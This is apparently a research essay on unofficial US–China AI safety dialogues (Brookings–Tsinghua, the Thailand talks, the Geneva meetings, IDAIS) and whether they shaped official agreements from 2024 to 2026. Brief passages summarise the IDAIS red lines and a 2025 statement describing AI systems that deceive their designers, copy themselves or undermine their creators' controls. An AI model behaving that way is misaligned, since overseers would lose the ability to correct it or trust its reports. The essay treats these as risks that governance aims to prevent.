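Biologists faced a simpler political problem than arms control in the 1970s. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974, some of the field's leaders asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

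The biologists at Asilomar were regulating their own experiments, so an agreement among them could take effect almost at once. Even complete agreement among the physicists at Pugwash could not by itself stop a nuclear test. The Asilomar organisers invited journalists, who had to hold their stories until the meeting was over. Publicity helped the biologists, who needed the public to believe that they were taking the risk seriously and did not have to explain to a hostile government at home why they had agreed with the enemy.

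### When influence is easiest to see

The Kazakhstan project had three advantages that the other cases mostly lacked. American and Soviet scientists had been discussing arms control for almost thirty years. Gorbachev wanted evidence that he was serious about a ban. And the scientists could measure what they wanted to know, which was how well their instruments detected explosions of known size.

By the test-ban negotiations of 1962–63, the scientists had been in contact for years, and the American and Soviet leaders both wanted an agreement. The scientists could estimate what a seismic station would detect, but they could not calculate whether three inspections a year were enough, because that depended on how much risk of cheating each government would accept. The argument against missile defence had a stronger technical basis, but in 1967 the Soviet premier did not want to hear it. Pugwash's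 statements on the Vietnam War addressed questions whose answers could not be checked, and they mainly irritated the Johnson administration, which was unwilling to listen.

Good contacts between scientists could also break down for reasons unrelated to arms control. China's Zhou Peiyuan attended several early Pugwash conferences, but his government withdrew after 1960 and did not return until 1985. Evangelista notes that the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan could also hinder arms control cooperation.

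These conditions may partly explain why historians can see influence, as well as why it occurred. A seismic station leaves recordings, but Pugwash's leaders avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, so an informal remark could have changed a minister's mind without leaving any trace. Scientists also need a receptive leader for their advice to have any effect, but the more a leader already wants an agreement, the harder it is to show that he would not have reached it without them.

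## How the AI safety dialogues have been built

Unofficial talks on AI between Chinese and Western participants mostly follow one of two Cold War models. In some, a small group meets privately for years and publishes little, as at Pugwash. In others, well-known scientists sign a public warning, as Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell did in 1955, and then take it to governments. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints one of the recent warnings, draws the comparison with 1955.

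Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows AI safety in China, has counted 12 dialogues between China and Western countries. Any such total depends on whether series or individual meetings are counted. The dialogues described below comprise four series and at least 17 meetings.

### Private talks on military AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing began discussing AI and national security in 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private donors, have funded the talks, and the teams meet in neutral countries. They met about twice a year through the pandemic and a change of American president, and held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024.

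The teams wanted to know how each country decides where to use AI in its national security systems, and whether they could agree on limits. Brookings reports that they agreed in general terms that weapons that use AI should comply with international law and remain under appropriate human control, and that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

They also found that they needed a glossary. In Munich they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that their two governments had already published, rather than trying to write shared ones. If one government called a weapon autonomous only if nobody could recall it after launch, while the other included any weapon that picks its own targets, both could promise not to use autonomous weapons and mean different things. Comparing definitions exposes such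 a difference without requiring either team to depart from its government's position.

The teams were slow to publish jointly. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, published an essay on the subject in December 2020. The glossary followed more than three years later. Brookings says the teams worked discreetly in part to help the two governments become confident enough to discuss these subjects directly.

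A second group has worked in a similar way. It met in Thailand in May 2024, and two of its American members described the talks in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who spoke anonymously. The article does not name the organiser. The group began discussing AI in about 2018, when one of the experts suggested it.

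The anonymous official said that the Chinese participants preferred to start with broad principles, and that the Americans used simulated cases to show why principles were not enough. In one exercise, an imaginary country's weapon hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot. The algorithm was at fault, and nobody had intended the attack. Participants soon realised that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this explanation unless the country responsible could show that it had done a great deal of safety work beforehand.

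The group therefore turned to more practical questions. By about 2020 it was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalled that the two sides talked past each other until they put their definitions in writing. A recurring problem was that the Chinese used a word translators rendered as "platform" where the Americans said "system". The group then moved on to how armed forces should test AI, and how to investigate an accident when neither country would let the other's inspectors in. The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finish a set of proposed testing standards. They had met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them again afterwards.

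### AI companies in Geneva

Neither of these dialogues centred on the companies that build the most advanced systems. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, tried to involve them. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the group had held two confidential meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023 (*US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*). Scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. A news article reposted by Today in the Markets in March 2024 also mentioned closed-door meetings between leading AI companies and Chinese experts.

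ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to the Financial Times. The meetings therefore brought together Western company staff and Chinese academics and institute researchers. The Western participants could describe their employers' safety practices from the inside, but the Chinese participants could not do this for the leading Chinese developers. This was a serious gap if the aim was to compare how companies in the two countries control their systems. The Shaikh Group published no joint text, so outsiders know about the meetings only because people talked to a journalist.

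### Five public statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), by contrast, issued public statements. Four scientists convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The Safe AI Forum, which now organises the series, became independent of FAR.AI in the second half of 2024 and, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the series had held five meetings by June 2026, each of which ended in a public statement.

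The first statement came out on 31 October 2023, less than two weeks after the meeting ended. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints it in English and Chinese. The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and order independent audits. They also wanted governments to define "red lines", and developers to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, including every copy. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund safety and governance research in at least the same proportion.

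The first group had asked for red lines without saying what they were. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, named five. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
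- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The other rules depend on the last one, because a test for dangerous abilities doesn't work if the system can hide them. The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. They also proposed an unusually strong penalty, making access to global markets depend on whether an international audit found that a country's regulations met a common standard. Bengio said governments around the world should impose the red lines.

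The Beijing meeting also set a pattern for reaching officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says participants agreed the text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) says that in Venice that September, policy experts and former heads of state joined only after the scientists had developed their statement. This order may have protected the drafting from officials' caution, but it also meant that officials could comment on the proposals but not help shape them.

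The Venice meeting worked on how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model may be approaching a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument meant to convince scientists that the design is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training or release. The signatories also wanted research into ways for states to check one another's claims, such as independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips.

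The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, while the Shanghai statement describes some existing systems as able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so the newsletter is not an independent assessment of its importance, but the change in wording is easy to check.

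In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and chose a narrower subject, the use of AI by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The resulting text, *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), forecasts that on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some state-level abilities to launch cyberattacks within a year. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model would be tested and its release delayed, and to put this in a legal agreement instead of relying on voluntary promises alone. They also wanted governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

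The London text also names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, while the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements don't name any country. It may be easier to name the two rivals when the threat comes from a third party. A rule against building a dangerous model restrains each government's own companies, and each government may suspect the other of cheating, whereas both lose if a criminal group shuts down hospitals. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, a private one about security, describe the same shared fear of non-state actors that emerged in the scientists' public dialogue.

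### Who signed

One reasonable criticism of the AI dialogues is that foreign-policy and military professionals outnumber technical experts and people from AI companies. A group of former officials could reach a sensible agreement that engineers can't carry out. David Edelman, an American member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, points out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came mainly from the private sector and that no state has a monopoly on it.

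The criticism seems to fit the two dialogues on military AI. Members named in public accounts include Allen, Shanahan, Fu Ying, Edelman and Ryan Hass, a former White House official. None of them is known mainly as an AI researcher. But members who speak to the press may not be typical, and retired officers are an obvious choice for talks about weapons.

The criticism is mostly wrong for IDAIS. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI* lists the signatories of the first four statements. The table groups them by listed job and main field. Some of these groupings are debatable, so the figures for technical researchers are approximate.

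| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China | Technical researchers | Working for AI companies | Had signed an earlier IDAIS statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 14 | 0 | – |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 3 | 21 |

Nobody on these lists has a military post. Technical researchers were a majority every time, although their share fell from about three-quarters to about half as the organisers brought in more lawyers, policy researchers and former politicians. The criticism about companies is stronger, because company employees account for only 8 of the 106 signatures. Six came from people at Chinese companies such as Zhipu AI and ByteDance. The other two came from Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai and was the only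 signatory employed by a major Western developer.

This almost reverses the Geneva meetings, where the company staff were Western. Neither dialogue included engineers from leading companies in both countries. Technical conferences may attract them more easily. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda that followed a scientific meeting in May 2026, lists a Huawei employee among its contributors.

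The Chinese share of IDAIS signatories depended heavily on where the group met. Only 4 of 19 signatories worked in China at the first meeting, in England, compared with 13 of 24 in Beijing. Travel and visas may explain some of the change, but a local partner probably explains more, since the Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the Beijing meeting and three of its leaders signed. Meeting in different countries let each side take a turn as the majority, but among the first three meetings, only Beijing's statement had nearly equal numbers of Chinese and non-Chinese signatories.

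Some signatories also worked for public bodies. They included an OECD official, a senior manager at Singapore's media and technology regulator, and two people from a Chinese institute that advises the government on AI standards. IDAIS is therefore closer to Track 1.5 than its emphasis on scientists suggests.

A list of signatories doesn't show who attended but declined to sign. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not among the 32 signatories. He may have had an institutional reason for not signing, but "consensus" here means agreement among those who signed, and some attendees may not have shared it.

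### Early but specific

The 19 signatories at the Ditchley meeting came from several countries and met for three days, yet they agreed on the demand for one-third of research spending. That demand would earn all four points on the test proposed earlier for recommendations, since it specifies who should act and what they should do, sets a measurable limit and goes beyond existing government policy. If drafting in public makes people cautious, a dialogue that publishes after its first meeting should have produced a vaguer text.

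The one-third figure is imprecise because the signatories did not define safety spending. For example, a company that spends 900 million dollars a year on AI research would be expected to spend 300 million on safety. If it already spends 200 million on making its models follow instructions and counts that as safety, it needs to find only another 100 million. Other parts of the statement are vaguer. It calls for registration above "a certain capability threshold" without giving one, and the Beijing red lines rely on words such as "unduly" and "substantially". Futurism found the Venice text relatively vague about the risks. Even so, these statements are much more specific than a general call for cooperation, which counts against the prediction.

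The most likely explanation is that the organisers invited people who already agreed. Two of the partners in the first meeting, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR.AI, exist to make AI safer. Bengio had signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed both that statement and a March 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. Max Tegmark, president of the institute that published the call for a pause, was also at Ditchley.

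The four conveners of the Ditchley meeting had probably settled on the demand for a third of spending before they arrived. On 24 October 2023, four days after the meeting and a week before the statement appeared, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and colleagues released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The paper calls for companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. All four conveners were among its two dozen authors, and a paper with that many authors takes longer than four days to write.

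Prior agreement makes a large difference when every signatory has a veto. If 19 people decide independently, increasing each one's chance of accepting a sentence from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance that all of them accept it from about 14 to about 83 per cent. If the participants already largely agreed, the conveners could therefore get a demanding sentence accepted in three days without persuading anyone.

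Another possible explanation is that the signatories were asking other people to pay. Nobody who signed at Ditchley worked for a leading AI company, and academics risk little by telling companies how to spend their money. But the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing text, which repeats the demand. They signed in a personal capacity, which did not commit their companies, but signing must have been riskier for them than for a professor.

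The later statements are vaguer about funding but more specific about some safety measures. By Venice, the fixed third had become a call for research funds that should grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, and the London text sets no share. Perhaps a larger and more varied group could no longer agree on a number. The proposals for safety cases and for limits on access to models with advanced hacking abilities are more detailed than anything in the first statement.

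The slow dialogues are hard to use as a comparison. After nine meetings, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams were publishing definitions that governments had already written. Those definitions would score almost nothing as recommendations, but the teams were trying to prevent misunderstanding. The Thailand group's testing standards might score well, but they were still a draft when its members described them.

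Researchers could test the explanation by checking each recommendation against what the signatories had published before the meeting. Recommendations that nobody had proposed are the most likely to have come from the dialogue itself. Organisers could run a stronger test by drawing half of the next group by lot from experienced AI researchers who think the risk of catastrophe is low. If that group wrote an equally specific text in three days, prior agreement would not be the main reason. If it produced only a paragraph about the value of cooperation, the prediction about early texts would still hold for groups that start out divided.

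### What repeated meetings added

Edelman says the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He means that neither government trusts the other on AI, but both fear AI could draw them into a war neither wants. This is close to what Kelman called "working trust."

The former official in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach decision-makers faster. These participants seem to have wanted some of their remarks to reach the other government, and to have needed privacy mainly from the press and the public. The usual advice, by contrast, is that participants must trust each other to keep their remarks private.

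Participants could still speak bluntly. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four chance of an accident, he asked whether the result would be "one dead American". He may have been joking. The dialogue continued, and participants later discussed detailed standards for testing and for investigating accidents.

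Hass describes progress over seven years as jagged. Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become more productive. This pattern fits Saunders's five stages, in which a group may spend several meetings airing complaints before it is ready to analyse a problem. Outside events, such as a new technology or a better political mood, could also explain the jumps by making an old subject easier to discuss. Hass doesn't date the jumps, so nobody can yet match them to either cause. A funder who judged such a dialogue after two unproductive meetings might cancel it just before it became useful.

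IDAIS has more visible continuity. Its members asked for red lines at the first meeting, listed them at the second and discussed enforcement at the third. The share of signatories who had signed before rose from 11 of 24 in Beijing to 21 of 32 in Shanghai. A stable core probably made it easier to build on earlier texts. This is evidence of cumulative work, but not necessarily of the candour expected of a private group. Public statements leave out whatever participants admitted to each other, such as a weakness in their own country's safety testing.

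### Slow and private, fast and public

The private dialogues kept the people with the closest ties to government and gave both governments, in Edelman's words, "total deniability". Their members could discuss a fatal weapons accident without anyone at home having to defend the conversation. IDAIS gave up some of that protection by publishing its proposals, so anyone can read them, compare them from year to year and see who supports them. Its members also made bolder demands, as the autonomy dilemma predicts for a group further from government. However, the private groups may have proposed equally bold ideas in drafts that only officials have seen.

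The two models share people and funding. Fu Ying was a leading figure in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The Berggruen Institute helped fund the first dialogue and co-hosted the Venice meeting of the second. The table compares the four designs.

| Dialogue | Start | Members | Frequency | Privacy | First public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
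| Brookings–Tsinghua | 2019 | Specialists in national security and technology, including former officials | About twice a year up to early 2024 | Closed meetings, with general summaries from the organisers | An essay by its leaders in December 2020, with a joint glossary from 2024 |
| Military-AI talks reported from Thailand | AI on the agenda from about 2018 | Retired officers, former officials and other experts with government ties | Repeated meetings at unstated intervals | Closed meetings, with private briefings for officials | No joint text reported by May 2024, when two members gave interviews |
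| Shaikh Group, Geneva | July 2023 | Staff of North American AI companies and experts from Chinese institutions | Two meetings in 2023 | Confidential until a press report in January 2024 | No joint text |
| IDAIS | October 2023 | Mostly AI scientists, with a growing number of governance experts | Five meetings by June 2026 | Private discussion, followed by a public text with named signatories | A statement within two weeks of the first meeting |

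## Whether unofficial talks shaped official US–China action on AI

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already met nine times when the US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Over the next two and a half years, the two countries' leaders made a commitment about nuclear weapons and agreed that their governments should warn each other of serious AI incidents. Unofficial experts had supported both ideas, and some now claim part of the credit.

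### From Geneva to Washington

The American team in Geneva came from the National Security Council and the State Department. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from agencies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while Washington saw them as a way to manage a risky technology. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on AI chips. Both sides called the discussion constructive but issued no joint statement and announced no joint project.

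In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House announced that the two sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The leaders had never formally said this before.

The commitment covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the systems that detect an attack or advise on how to respond. A president with ten minutes to react to an AI system's false report of incoming missiles would still control the decision, and might make a catastrophic one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on more detailed limits and to bring in other nuclear powers, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue.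 Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The official AI talks then lapsed. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments negotiated mostly about chips and computing power. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Sun's centre, called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

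Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and four days later China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an AI dialogue between their governments. The White House had not formally announced it, but the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told CNBC that the two countries would discuss how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

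The talks began in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. Responsibility had therefore passed from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs.

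Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

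In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

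### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article on a news aggregation site, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Accounts from official sources and news agencies support only a weaker claim.

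Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to a report by Xinhua, China's official news agency, carried by Global Times (2026). The report mentions no agreed guardrails. The Chinese readout also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

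Trump went further the next day, telling reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a National Public Radio report.

Bessent described a separate understanding on the same day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding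 would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The leaders therefore seem to have agreed to work on guardrails and, if Bessent is right, to have accepted a principle about military AI. They did not settle on any guardrails, and the word "minimum" does not appear in Xinhua's account or in the remarks by Trump and Bessent quoted by news agencies.

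Bessent also described the military principle in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would require a person's approval before a ship's defences could shoot down a small drone, but the second probably would not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

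The leaders' conversation was separate from the follow-up exchange that the White House had promised to hold by November. On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins") that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. This is evidence that they scheduled the meeting, but whether they held it remains unconfirmed.

### Tracing the 2024 nuclear statement

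The 2024 statement is the best test of whether unofficial talks shaped official policy, because a participant in such talks has made a specific claim about it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who took part in the military-AI talks in Thailand, told KPBS that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". The talks may have helped without being necessary.

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. Researchers list the rival explanations, work out what evidence they would expect to find if each were true, and look for it. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be under one explanation than under the others.

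Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a check on whether evidence exists that must exist if an explanation is true. For example, Shanahan must be wrong if unofficial groups never discussed human control of nuclear weapons before November 2024. Showing that they did discuss it would prove little, since it's possible that nobody in government was listening. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very hard to account for if the explanation were false, such as a dated Chinese government memo recommending the statement because of what experts had reported from a dialogue. Outsiders can rarely see such evidence even when an explanation is true, so failing to find it is only weak evidence against Shanahan.

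The statement has at least three other possible explanations. One is that officials negotiated it themselves. AI Safety in China, a Concordia AI newsletter, says that the official dialogue in Geneva "produced" the agreement. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, also mentions that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

Another possibility is that neither government had to give anything up to make the statement. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to say the same. Finally, Biden and Xi may simply have wanted something to announce at their last meeting.

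| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial talks made the statement possible | Dialogue members agreed on the principle beforehand and briefed both governments, and officials outside the dialogue confirm that this mattered | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle. Briefings on nuclear decisions and independent confirmation remain unchecked |
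| Officials negotiated it themselves | Nuclear control was on the official agenda in 2024, and officials exchanged drafts | Kimmel mentions an official working group. Its agenda and any drafts remain unchecked |
| It cost neither side anything | Both governments already had the policy and changed nothing afterwards | The United States already had the policy. China's private position beforehand is unclear |
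| The leaders wanted an announcement | The agreement came at a summit and led to little further work | It came at Biden and Xi's last meeting, and no official AI dialogue followed until September 2026 |

Shanahan's account passes the hoop test. In its account of meetings up to February 2024, Brookings reported that its team and Tsinghua's had agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But the principle was so common by then that similar wording doesn't show where the official statement came from. An unusual phrase or definition that appeared first in a dialogue's papers would be much better evidence.

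There is also some evidence that the talks had a route into government. American members of the Thailand group were in touch with the Pentagon, but the two who described the talks did not say they had briefed anyone about nuclear decisions.

The United States had already adopted the policy and asked China to match it, so the question is why China agreed. Evidence of briefings in Beijing would therefore be more useful than evidence of briefings in Washington. A Chinese official's statement that reports from unofficial meetings had reassured his colleagues would be much stronger evidence than an American participant's account.

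The closest thing to confirmation comes from Sarah Beran, the former Biden official, who said the American side used Track II to test ideas for resuming military talks. This makes Shanahan's account more plausible, because the same administration was dealing with the same government on a related subject. But in the KPBS article that quotes them both, only Shanahan connects Track II to the nuclear statement. Beran's silence on this is only weak evidence against Shanahan's account, since journalists leave out most of what people tell them.

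Researchers could next read the Brookings (2025) transcript of an event held two months after the statement. The speakers included Xiao Qian and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. Researchers could also interview members of the official working group to find out who first proposed the wording and why China accepted it.

These explanations could all be true. Years of unofficial discussion may have made Chinese specialists comfortable with the subject, after which officials wrote the sentence and the leaders welcomed something to announce. In that case Track II contributed, but the statement might have come about without it. The evidence is consistent with such a contribution but does not support the claim that Track II was necessary, especially as Washington already had the policy and the two governments had their own working group.

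### How much a confirmation would be worth

An invented example shows why an official's testimony would matter much more than a participant's. Its numbers are not estimates of what happened in 2024.

Suppose a researcher initially sees a 30 per cent chance that unofficial talks had a real influence on an official statement. A participant then says they did. The researcher thinks a participant would be 90 per cent likely to say this if it were true, and still 60 per cent likely if it were false, because people who have spent years on a dialogue tend to believe it mattered.

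In 100 such cases, the talks would have real influence in 30, and participants would claim influence in 27 of those. Participants would also claim influence in 42 of the 70 cases where the talks had none. Only 27 of the 69 claims would therefore be correct, so a claim of influence should raise the researcher's estimate from 30 to 39 per cent.

Next, an official who did not take part independently confirms the story. The researcher thinks such confirmation is 50 per cent likely if the influence was real, since many officials would not know or would not say, and only 10 per cent likely if it was not. Confirmation would come in 13.5 of the 27 true cases and 4.2 of the 42 false ones, so the estimate rises to 13.5 out of 17.7, or 76 per cent.

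If the researcher asks the officials who ought to know and none confirms it, the estimate falls to 26 per cent, slightly below where it started. If the researcher has not asked, the estimate should stay at 39 per cent.

With these numbers, about four independent participants would provide as much evidence as one independent official. Participants in the same dialogue are rarely independent, because they have heard one another tell the story. An official who only repeats what a participant told her should not change the estimate. Both pieces of evidence together would raise a starting estimate of 10 per cent to 45 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 88 per cent.

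For the 2024 statement, we have the participant's testimony but no independent confirmation. Beran's account of the military talks might justify a higher initial estimate of the probability that unofficial talks influenced the statement, but it can't substitute for that confirmation.

### Whether experts prepared the 2026 steps

Some experts also describe their work as preparation for the official talks of 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, written in the week of the May summit, Kelly and Beall described their "quiet preparatory work" in Shanghai and Beijing, where they had built relationships and looked for common ground. They called this the kind of foundation that serious dialogue requires. But they were judging their own project, and their work could have been useful to the official talks without being the reason they took place.

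They were mainly concerned with humans losing control of AI. Bessent, by contrast, said the official talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. This aim is closer to the London statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which scientists had agreed only a month earlier. But the reason Bessent gave for concern was how quickly models were improving, and his first example was Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. According to OODA Loop's *U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry*, which summarises a press report from before the summit, both governments similarly recognised that powerful models could cause crises neither was prepared to manage. New models therefore explain the timing better than the dialogues do, since experts had been warning about these risks for years.

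Unofficial proposals resemble the September agreement more closely. In May, Xiao Qian had recommended technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a way for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. By November, Bessent was promising both. Xiao works at the centre that runs the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so she is in a position to carry ideas between the two tracks.

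Still, two governments looking for a modest agreement on AI could easily have thought of an incident channel without expert advice. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the American and Chinese militaries already have an agreement under which they discuss safety at sea. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, bases its proposal for regular talks partly on that agreement.

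Official talks may also have influenced unofficial ones. Before the September summit, Beran said that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations was considering how to use any remarks the presidents made about AI to start a discussion at its next unofficial meeting.

### What former officials thought was feasible

Before the same summit, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety which AI subjects the governments could usefully discuss. The former officials had all taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. Both groups gave each of twelve topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for feasibility (the chance that an official dialogue would make meaningful progress) and one for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

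The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two of the twelve topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics did best:

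- the risk that AI could help people use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse;
- risks from non-state actors;
- a renewal of talks on nuclear risk.

He thinks the first three did well because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and because the two governments' interests generally align.

Thirteen people are too few to show much about what former officials or AI safety experts in general think. If one former official had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale. Even if the seven former officials had been a random sample and had all agreed, up to 35 per cent of all former officials could have disagreed with them, because a sample of seven would miss every dissenter about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

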